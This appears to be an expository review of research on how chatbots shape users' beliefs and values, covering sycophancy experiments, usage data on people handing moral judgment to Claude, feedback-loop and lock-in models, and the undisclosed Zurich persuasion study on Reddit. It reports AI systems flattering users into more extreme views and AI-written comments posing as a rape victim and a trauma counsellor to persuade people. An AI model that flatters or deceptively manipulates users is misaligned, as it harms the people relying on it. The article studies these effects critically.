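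The reply's tone, warm or machine-like, made no detectable difference to these judgments. Participants trusted the writer more when they believed it was a human, but labeling the reply as AI-written did not detectably reduce its influence, much as in the experiments on moral advice. People who considered the adviser objective showed larger effects, but the researchers measured perceived objectivity after the reply, so people may have called the adviser objective because the reply had convinced them.

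None of the experiments had a neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without that condition, the table can't show how much of each gap comes from endorsement making people feel more justified and how much from disapproval making them feel less justified.

This affects how worrying the results are. The imagined dilemmas at least came with a popular verdict that the person was wrong, but the real conflicts did not. According to a preprint of the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes situations. Some participants had presumably done nothing wrong, and a chatbot that talked them into apologising would have served them no better than one that talked a guilty person out of it. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is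 a stronger reason to think they gave poor advice.

### One-sided facts and flattery

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral conversation. Hedrih (2026) describes the study in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In it, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short chat with GPT-4o. For three groups, the researchers instructed the model to validate the participant's view, question it, or talk about cats and dogs. A fourth group discussed gun control with a model that had no special instructions.

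*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04. The questioning chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points. Regression to the mean can't explain the first result, because it would make extreme ratings more moderate. It could produce a result like the second, but it should have affected the cats-and-dogs group just as much.

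The model without instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This suggests that GPT-4o did not, by default, entrench people's views on gun control the way a deliberately flattering version did.

A second experiment extended the comparison to abortion, immigration and healthcare with GPT-5. A third, with 1,183 people and three different models, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. The validating version left people with more extreme attitudes than the questioning version only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation explained why people enjoyed the conversations. So the chatbots seem to have entrenched opinions mainly by supplying evidence for one side, just as facts accounted for most of the effect in the debunking dialogues.

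*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how one-sided evidence can mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose a woman is trying to work out the rule behind some sets of three numbers (the example is invented). She thinks the rule is "three even numbers", but a friend thinks any three numbers will do, and she considers both equally likely. If the friend is right and the numbers come up at random, a set will be all even only one time in eight. Each all-even set should therefore multiply her odds by 8:

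1:1 → 8:1 → 64:1.

After two sets, she is 98% sure of her idea because she treats them as random examples. But if a chatbot picked both sets because they matched her idea, they are no evidence for it.

In the paper's experiment, people tested their guesses about such a rule with the help of a chatbot. Among the 105 who used a GPT model without special instructions, confidence in their own guess rose by 5.4 points on average (d = 0.24). Because this is a change within one group, it doesn't by itself show the chatbot's effect. But the paper reports that this default chatbot's effects were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses, and that people who were shown random examples of the true rule saw numbers that contradicted their guesses.

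A default model entrenched guesses about numbers but not attitudes to gun control, possibly because models have learned to present both sides of famous political disputes, while nothing about a number puzzle prompts them to do so. The two experiments also measured different things, and a person can become surer of a view without adopting a more extreme one.

### When the model disagrees

In the University of Michigan study of 482 adults, an AI reply that disagreed with people's choice in a personal dilemma did not significantly lower their confidence. They tended to call such an AI machine-like, which suggests that they discounted what it told them.

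This seems to conflict with the gun-control experiment, in which the questioning chatbot did moderate people's views, but sample size may explain some of the conflict. The questioning chatbot made attitudes only about 2 points less extreme, and the Michigan study could easily have missed a similarly small fall in confidence. If changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, even a comparison of two groups of 241 would usually miss a 2-point fall. The Michigan result is therefore good evidence against a large effect of disagreement, but not against a small one.

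The replies also differed. A single reply about whether to forgive an unfaithful partner can include few facts, and Rathje and colleagues found that disagreement without facts moderated attitudes no more than agreement without facts. In the conspiracy experiments, the model had plenty of evidence, disagreed with people for several rounds, and lowered their belief considerably.

A chatbot can influence people even when they have a low opinion of it. Participants in the gun-control experiments thought the questioning chatbot was highly biased and the validating one unbiased, but the questioning chatbot still moderated their attitudes.

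Measuring average confidence may also miss the effect of disagreement. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, distinguish a belief switch, where someone abandons their initial stance, from a belief shift, where their conviction strengthens or weakens. A reply that agrees with someone can only produce a shift, but one that disagrees might persuade a few people to switch and strengthen the conviction of others, and these effects could cancel out in the average.

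The Michigan study helps to interpret the experiments on personal conflicts, which had no neutral condition. If disagreement has little effect on how people see their own dilemmas, the endorsing replies probably caused most of the gap in how strongly participants felt they were in the right. This is only a guess, because the disapproving chatbot in the live experiment had eight rounds to argue its view and may have shifted opinions too.

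Outside experiments, users can also avoid disagreement. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose validating chatbots over ones that challenged them, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were about 13% more willing to return to an endorsing model. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, one of which followed people for three weeks. When offered a choice of response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues report that people chose it because it made them feel the most understood, not for the quality of its advice.

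## Records of real use

In an experiment, the researcher decides who talks to a chatbot, about what and for how long, whereas in ordinary use people make these choices themselves. Many never ask a chatbot anything that touches on their values. Records of real use can show how often people do ask, and sometimes what they do with the answer, but it is much harder to tell from these records whether the answer changed anyone's opinions or moral judgments.

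### How many people ask, and for what

OpenAI's chief executive claimed that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) concludes from surveys and usage data that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. If that share held for ChatGPT, up to 160 million of its weekly users would do so.

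*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on topics. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%, and three topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) made up nearly 80% of conversations. According to United Nations University's summary of the study, practical guidance accounted for about 29%, and seeking information grew from 14% to 24%.

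These broad categories don't separate out moral questions or news. Practical guidance includes workout plans and tutoring, and tutoring alone accounts for about 10% of all messages. Seeking information includes questions about yesterday's election as well as questions about the height of a mountain. The closest figure for moral guidance comes from conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude.

### Asking for a moral verdict

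Sharma and McCain, with two co-authors from outside Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations held on the company's consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they used language models to read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, graded the rest on whether they could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

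The researchers call a value judgment distorted when it does not fit the person's own values. In their example, someone who thinks a forest matters discusses a building project with a chatbot and, without noticing the pressure, comes to think that economic needs should override protecting the forest. But a transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are. So the researchers graded the potential for distortion, which for value judgments means how far the user handed moral judgment over to the model. Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the work:

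| Grade | What the user does | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the model's opinion on values | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for verdicts, such as "tell me if I'm a good person" | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Hands over moral judgment systematically, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance" | 1 in 2,100 |

Together the three grades cover about 2% of conversations. If people had 100 million chatbot conversations a day and Claude's rates applied to all of them, about 48,000 a day would be severe. But Claude's users may not be typical. About 40% of these conversations were about software development, which makes up a small share of ChatGPT's use. Moral questions could therefore well be more common on ChatGPT.

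The grades measure delegation, not influence. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding may be counted even if she hears the answer she had already reached, while a man whose opinion drifts because a writing assistant keeps offering him the same arguments is not. The definition of distortion also takes a person's values as given. If a chatbot changed those values, the person's new judgments would fit the new values, and it is unclear whether they would still count as distorted.

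The severe rate is also uncertain because severe cases are so rare. If one conversation in 4,000 were truly severe, and the grading model caught them all but also wrongly labeled one in 4,000 of the others as severe, the measured rate would be about one in 2,000, and half of the flagged conversations would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues checked the model against human graders and found that over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human grade. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

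Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the most likely to have moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, at about 8%, compared with under 1% for software development. In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, the model most often passed judgment on someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgments and rarely argued with them, whereas participants in most of the experiments on moral advice read a recommendation whether they wanted one or not.

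The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found them for beliefs in 0.048% of the conversations and for actions in 0.018%. The actions included sending messages that Claude had drafted and then regretting it, with some users writing "It wasn't me." The researchers found no distorted value judgments in this sample, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation. This method would miss the people whose moral outlook had changed most, because they would have nothing to regret.

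### A rise over time, and good ratings

Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions rose over that period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the release can't fully explain it. More people were discussing relationships and other high-risk topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles, and the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

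As a hypothetical example of the last of these, suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 involve handing over a decision and 450 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model halves the complaints to 225, the same 50 conversations make up 6.5% of the remaining 775, up from 5%, even though users are handing over no more decisions than before.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to others. This fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies. Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs that a distorted value judgment or action had actually occurred. This is partly a result of the method, because the grading model often used regret to identify such cases. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings.

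These ratings matter because companies have long used people's preferences to train their models, often through a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite overreach, then used a preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgment as replies chosen without it, so this preference model didn't favor such replies, as users seemed to, or make them less common.

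### Acting on advice after the chat

Transcripts usually end before people act on the conversation, but an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, later asked people what they had done in their own lives. A representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a personal problem with health, work or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered further questions.

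Among participants who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they followed the model's advice. They were nearly as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they followed it. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the overall share who said they followed its advice only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

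The three-quarters who reported following the chatbot's advice include some people who would have done the same thing anyway. A man who already meant to start running, for example, will truthfully report that he followed a chatbot's advice to run. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following advice, since the model offered suggestions there too. People were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which hints that the advice did more than confirm existing plans. However, the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, and all of these figures rely on people's own accounts of what they did.

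Advice on personal problems did not leave people better off than a chat about hobbies. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported greater improvements in well-being than those who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. The researchers also filtered out harmful replies. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

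People may be more selective about moral advice than these figures suggest. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that few people in experiments by Landes and colleagues adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In the trolley experiments, advice with no argument worked as well as advice with one, so a bad argument may be less persuasive than no argument. People can also follow advice without changing their values. Someone who phones an estranged brother because a chatbot suggested it may care about family no more than before.

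### An undisclosed test on Reddit

For about four months, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to measure persuasion among people who did not know they were in a study. The experiment ended in a scandal. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can award a symbol called a delta to anyone who changes their view. The Decoder reports that the researchers' 1,783 comments received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments.

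The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers, who stayed anonymous, admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it, and that telling people would have made the study unfeasible. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, and a university spokesperson told Engadget that the researchers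 had decided not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

The remaining record is a preliminary draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which the researchers shared online and then removed from public access. Even without the ethical problems, it would be weak evidence about changing opinions. People post on this forum because they want to hear the other side. A delta may mean only that a reply seriously challenged the poster's view, and nobody asked the posters about their views again a month later. The false identities also weaken the evidence. A comment about sexual violence may persuade someone because its author claims to have survived it, and any human could have made the same false claim.

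A delta has one advantage over a survey rating, because the people who awarded these deltas could not have been trying to please a researcher. But to learn whether the model was more persuasive than a person, the researchers would have had to randomly assign human and AI commenters to the same kinds of posts.

### Borrowed words

The clearest sign of change outside the laboratory is in vocabulary. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the word "delve", which early versions used unusually often, became more common in scientific writing. People pasting in the model's text could explain this, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked at speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. In the current version of their preprint, which covers episodes up to April 2026, they analyse 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted.

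Researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had not existed. They took words that the model neither favours nor avoids and found a weighted mix of them whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before the release. They then used the mix's path after the release to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. If the estimate is that 100 of every 10,000 episodes would contain the word and 144 do, its use is 44% above the estimate.

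In science and technology podcasts, the use of words that language models favour was an estimated 22% to 63% higher 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The increase was a little over 30% in education and business podcasts and a weak 9% in a sample drawn from all categories, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis using earlier, false release dates for ChatGPT, so a trend already under way is an unlikely explanation.

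They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

This is good evidence that people pick up language from models without meaning to. It is little evidence that models change people's values, because choosing between "mug" and "cup" doesn't commit a person to any value. Someone can use the word "delve" whether they support or oppose the death penalty.

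The change could be shallow, as it was with "delve", whose use peaked around mid-2024 and then dropped. In the all-category sample, it ended 35% below the predicted level. The researchers suggest that people began avoiding the word once they recognized it as a sign of AI writing, while OpenAI's newer models also used it less. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed more common.

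Yakura and colleagues ask whether more consequential associations and ways of thinking might spread by the same route, but they have not tested this. A more informative study would track words that express a moral judgment. If people who used to call a partner thoughtless began to say "toxic", as Claude did in many of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, they might also come to judge the partner more harshly. But many people used "toxic" that way before chatbots existed, and Claude presumably learned it from them.

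### No comparable group without chatbots

Suppose a survey finds that 60% of regular chatbot users approve of assisted dying, compared with 50% of people who never use one. The gap might exist because the users are younger or less religious. Surveying the same users every year would not show whether chatbots changed their views, since a public debate about a new law might raise approval among everyone. As in the experiments, researchers would need a comparison group, in this case similar people who do not use chatbots.

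A comparable group of people who don't use chatbots is hard to find, because people often turn to a chatbot when something in their lives is changing. A man whose marriage is ending may spend weeks asking Claude about relationships and finish with a different view of what spouses owe each other. The divorce could explain both the questions and the new view. A neighbour of the same age and background whose marriage is fine would be a poor comparison. People who avoid chatbots also read text that others wrote with one and may pick up its ideas that way, so comparing them with users would understate the chatbots' effect.

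The existing records cannot be used to compare users with non-users, even imperfectly, because everyone in the Claude data had used Claude and the podcast data do not show which speakers had ever used ChatGPT.

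## From single shifts to lasting change across a population

Researchers have no comparable group of people who avoid chatbots, so they have to infer from experiments whether language models are slowly changing a society's values. Most of these experiments measured one shift after one conversation. A 2-point shift hardly matters if it fades before the next conversation, but it could matter a great deal if fifty more conversations follow and their effects add up. Simple arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions, and which of them researchers most need to test.

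### Adding up small shifts

Suppose that each exposure to a model's output moves a person's rating by e points in the same direction, and that a share r of any shift survives until the next exposure. Right after the third exposure, the person still has the whole of the third shift, a share r of the second and a share r² of the first. After many exposures, the total settles at

e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r).

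Suppose e = 2 on a 100-point scale and half of a shift remains after a month. These numbers are illustrative but plausible. GPT-4o's default history summaries moved readers by 2.5% of the scale, and in the British experiments about two-fifths of the effect of political conversations remained after a month. With one exposure a month, r is 0.5 and the total peaks at 2 / 0.5 = 4 points. With one a week, r is about 0.853, because a shift that shrinks by that factor every week halves in a month, and the total peaks at 2 / 0.147 = 13.6 points.

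Both totals level off. After four months, each is within about 6% of its limit, and if the exposure stops, less than 2% of the total remains six months later. On these assumptions, repeated exposure can keep an opinion shifted, but the opinion returns almost to where it started in the months after the exposure ends.

If a third of each shift never fades, and the rest fades faster so that half of the whole shift still remains after a month, each weekly exposure permanently adds two-thirds of a point. The total shift reaches about 40 points after a year and keeps growing. A person who started at 50 would reach the end of the scale in about 16 months, which is hard to believe of any real attitude.

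The assumption most likely to be wrong is that every exposure has the same effect. Someone who has heard an argument ten times has little left to learn from it. Suppose instead that the argument can move a person at most 20 points from where they started, and that each exposure moves them a tenth of the remaining distance. The first exposure moves them 2 points, but after they have moved 10 points, the next moves them only 1. If half of each shift fades in a month, the total shift from weekly exposure now peaks at 8.6 points.

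Opposing messages shrink the total further. If 60% of exposures push people 2 points one way and 40% push them 2 points the other way, the average push is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 points, a fifth of what it would be if every exposure pushed the same way. The table shows the total shift that a year of weekly exposure would produce under each set of invented assumptions.

| Assumptions | Shift after a year | Six months after exposure ends |
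| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything fades, half of it each month | 13.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Everything fades, with diminishing returns | 8.6 points | 0.1 points |
| Everything fades, with a 60/40 split | 2.7 points | under 0.1 points |
| A third never fades | 39.6 points | 34.7 points |
| A third never fades, with a 60/40 split | 7.9 points | 6.9 points |

Opposing messages slow the build-up of permanent shifts, but they stop it only if the two sides are balanced. Whether any of the shift is permanent therefore matters more than its initial size. A follow-up after one month can't settle this, because half of the shift remains at that point whether or not any of it is permanent.

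The longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, is more informative. After five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. If the effect had halved every month, at most 0.4 points would have remained, so the fading probably slows over time. But if a third of the effect were permanent, 4.3 points would have remained, which is above the plausible range. The illustration with a permanent third therefore overstates how much shifts in political opinions accumulate. It may not overstate this for conspiracy beliefs, where the effect faded less in the first two months.

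### Trials of repeated exposure

To replace the invented numbers with estimates, researchers would need to measure people's views across repeated conversations. They could randomly assign people to weekly conversations that always lean one way, to conversations that lean both ways, or to none. If people rated their views before and after each conversation, researchers could see how much each one shifts them and how much of that shift fades before the next.

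The wait after the last conversation would be the most important part of such a trial. On the assumptions above, and without diminishing returns, twelve weekly conversations would move people by 11.6 points if the effect fades completely and by 12.8 points if a third of it lasts. Few trials could detect that difference, but six months later the shifts would be 0.2 and 8.0 points.

Ibrahim and colleagues have run a trial with much of this design. They randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. But the conversations were about personal problems, and the researchers measured people's social lives and where they preferred to seek advice. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers working with OpenAI had people use AI every day for a month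 and tested whether their preferences between AI and human company changed. Similar trials could measure moral judgments or political attitudes.

Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, came closer on subject matter. Each of 770 Italian adults talked to one model about one topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how far it had changed their views. Someone who answers "30 out of 100" every week may have changed their views four times, or may be reporting the same change four times. Everyone talked to a model, so there is no comparison group, and the 770 are those who remained of the 2,644 people who registered. The conversations are public and will be useful for studying how people argue with a model, but they can't show whether its influence builds up.

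*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested "repeated interaction" through five short conversations in one session, so it could not measure whether effects faded afterward. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that their two-week follow-up cannot show whether the effects would persist, strengthen or fade over months or years.

Repeated conversations may also have effects that a single conversation does not reveal. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they were using it, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The items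 changed each week and there was no comparison group without the chatbot, so harder items or waning effort could explain the decline. If the decline is real, repeated correction did not make people better at spotting falsehoods on their own.

Later conversations with a chatbot may shift users' views at least as much as earlier ones. In *Tailored to you*, participants found the chatbot more competent and useful with each session and reported feeling closer to it. If growing trust makes people more receptive, the second month of conversations could change their views more than the first.

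### Many users and few models

People have always picked up opinions from many sources that lean different ways. Suppose a population consults a thousand advisers, each of whom pushes opinions about 2 points in a random direction. The pushes mostly cancel, and the average push is typically about 2 / √1000 = 0.06 points. If everyone consults the same adviser, the average push is the full 2 points.

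Chatbots resemble the single adviser more than newspapers or friends do. A handful of companies make the models that most people use, and the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested shifted opinions in much the same way. Surveys cited in *Tailored to you* found that around a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults use AI daily. The experiments with writing assistants also showed that people seldom notice a slant, so they have little reason to look for opposing views.

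People who never use a chatbot still read what others have written with one. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* examines how such text affects readers' impressions of the writer. In the main study, 1,501 British writers each gave their opinion on three political proposals, first in their own words and then by editing a paragraph from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from.

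When the same writers used AI, readers judged them to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The writers also seemed more alike. No two of the three models significantly distorted an impression in opposite directions. Telling writers about the distortions did not make them more likely to edit the text. The researchers cut the exaggeration of political stance by about half by generating several paragraphs and picking the one least likely to exaggerate. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph only 49% of the time, down from 59%, so a company that used this fix would make its product less popular.

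This is good evidence that the distortion is shared, but not that it leans in one political direction. Supporters of a policy seemed keener on it and opponents more hostile, so the average impression of public opinion might stay the same even as the two sides appeared further apart. No one has tested whether readers become more extreme themselves when other people seem more extreme to them.

In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.4 points more than human ones. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions most, and there was no detectable advantage where it had changed them least. The researchers take this as a sign that the distortion itself persuades. But AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the larger advantage could also be due to weak paragraphs being easier to outperform.

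### Learning from people and teaching them back

Companies train models on what people write and which answers people like. If a model's output changes people's opinions, later models may learn the changed opinions and pass them on more strongly. Glickman and Sharot tested part of this process, though not with a chatbot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024).

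Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image classifier, a program that learns to sort pictures, on these answers. The classifier labelled 65% of new sets as more sad.

A program can exaggerate a small bias in this way simply because it is trained to maximize accuracy. If a coin lands heads 53% of the time, the most accurate strategy is to predict heads every time. When the researchers trained the classifier on random answers of which 53% were "more sad", it gave that answer for every set. When the answers were accurate apart from a 3% bias, its own bias was also 3%. We would therefore expect the most exaggeration where human judgments are noisiest, and the retest studies suggest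 that judgments on contested moral questions are noisy.

A new group of 50 people next judged 300 sets of faces, answering each time before they saw the classifier's answer. They chose "more sad" 51% of the time at first and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. They had learned the bias, because they could not have copied an answer they had not yet seen. A parallel chain in which people learned from other people's answers produced no detectable increase.

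Part of the difference came from what people believed about the source. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, the figure in the last block was only 55%. Labelling moral advice as a machine's made little difference to its influence, but people may reasonably expect a machine to average twelve faces better than they can.

In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, alongside simple hand-coded algorithms. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 percentage points. A group of 50 people who worked only with that algorithm came to overestimate by about 5 points on average, and their bias grew as they continued. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had equal influence.

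The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular program that makes images from text. When asked for images of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After looking at these images, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. People who had looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

These experiments show that people can absorb a bias from repeated exposure without realising how much it has affected them, but they don't show a loop that keeps amplifying the bias. Glickman and Sharot never retrained the classifier on judgments from the people it had influenced, so the loop ran only once, and the group's bias stayed below the classifier's own 65%. Judging faces seen for half a second is also very different from holding a conviction about the death penalty. Glickman and Sharot say they don't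 know whether the bias lasts.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if the loop repeated many times. They use "lock-in" to mean a state in which some ideas or values become dominant and persistent while the alternatives decline or disappear.

In their mathematical model, a language model advises N − 1 users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each user keeps receiving new evidence. The language model gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the language model's answer a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own belief. The answer is partly built from the users' own earlier beliefs, but they treat it as independent evidence and so count the same evidence twice. Every trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by

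(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, their sum stays finite, just as e / (1 − r) does, and the group eventually finds the right answer. If the product is above 1, the echoes grow until early accidents outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, the threshold is easy to reach, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

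Lock-in is less certain for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users than that example suggests, because λ₁ would not stay at 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each member's opinion less weight as a group grows, and the same presumably goes for a language model. If the model averaged its users' beliefs, their weights would add up to 1 and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the model more than themselves, which is a much stronger condition, though some users might meet it on some subjects. The mathematics also leaves out conversations between users and anything the model learns independently of them.

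The researchers also ran a simulation in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from Reddit. Another copy of the model played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinion and sent back a summary, and the simulated people then updated their views. On all four topics, opinions that started out divided ended up clustered near one extreme. For example, the average opinion on whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should be remembered as a failure for not retiring moved from about the middle of the scale to about 0.9, where 1 is the extreme.

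If the authority had only averaged opinions, the simulated people should have met near the middle. Their move to the extremes suggests that the language model added its own leaning, which was easy because it played every part. The researchers had also instructed the simulated people to trust the authority, and these people received no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows one way lock-in could happen, but it is little evidence of how likely lock-in is among real people.

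Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models on one website over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas related to morality, politics or religion. The variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users, as the researchers had predicted, but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

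They found more support at the three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most outside influences change smoothly, so a sudden change in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

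Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the measure tracks what people write about, not what they think of it. If a new version of a chatbot is better at drafting essays on one religious text, more people may use it for that, and variety would then fall without anyone changing their mind. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops in variety occur. They suggest that companies could find out by randomly varying what their chatbots' users see.

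### Why election campaigns rarely change votes

Political campaigns have tried for decades to add up small shifts in opinion across a population, using large budgets and many messages. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) combines 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, home visits and advertising in the United States with nine new studies by Kalla and Broockman. The best estimate from the earlier experiments is that a contact in the last two months before a general election changes the vote of about one person in 800, and the most optimistic figure the data allow is about one in 175.

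Contact earlier in the year seemed to work better, but the effect did not last. In the 2016 Senate race in Ohio, canvassing in late August raised support for the Democratic candidate by roughly 6 points. That increase was no longer detectable by election day. Canvassing for the same candidate in the final weeks had no detectable effect, even at first.

Cancellation between the two campaigns' efforts doesn't explain this result, because the experiments assigned individual voters at random and the other side could not know whom to contact in reply. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters near an election have already heard all they care to hear from both sides, and that most of them decide by party label. Rival sources therefore push opinion in the opposite direction, as in the 60/40 example, and also leave each new message with less to add, which shrinks e towards zero.

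This is the strongest reason to doubt that small effects from chatbots will add up on familiar political questions, but it is weaker on other subjects. Campaigning did change votes by an average of 3.2 points in ballot measures, where voters decide a single question without a party label to guide them. Most subjects people ask chatbots about, such as an old strike or a quarrel with a friend, also have no party label, and often no rival campaign. Kalla and Broockman also note that campaigns might have cumulative effects that single-contact experiments miss, and the research on chatbots has the same gap.

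The way people use chatbots also limits how much these shifts accumulate. A user who asks about the death penalty once a year gets far less than weekly exposure, and in Anthropic's data only about 2% of conversations showed people handing over moral judgment even mildly. If one person in ten had the weekly exposure that leads to a 13.6-point shift, the average shift across the population would be under 1.4 points. People also prefer chatbots that agree with them, and such chatbots would not move a whole society in one direction.

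### What irreversible change would require

Some researchers worry that a society's values could change irreversibly, possibly steered by a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend). None of the experiments shows anything like this, and predicting it from their results requires several further assumptions.

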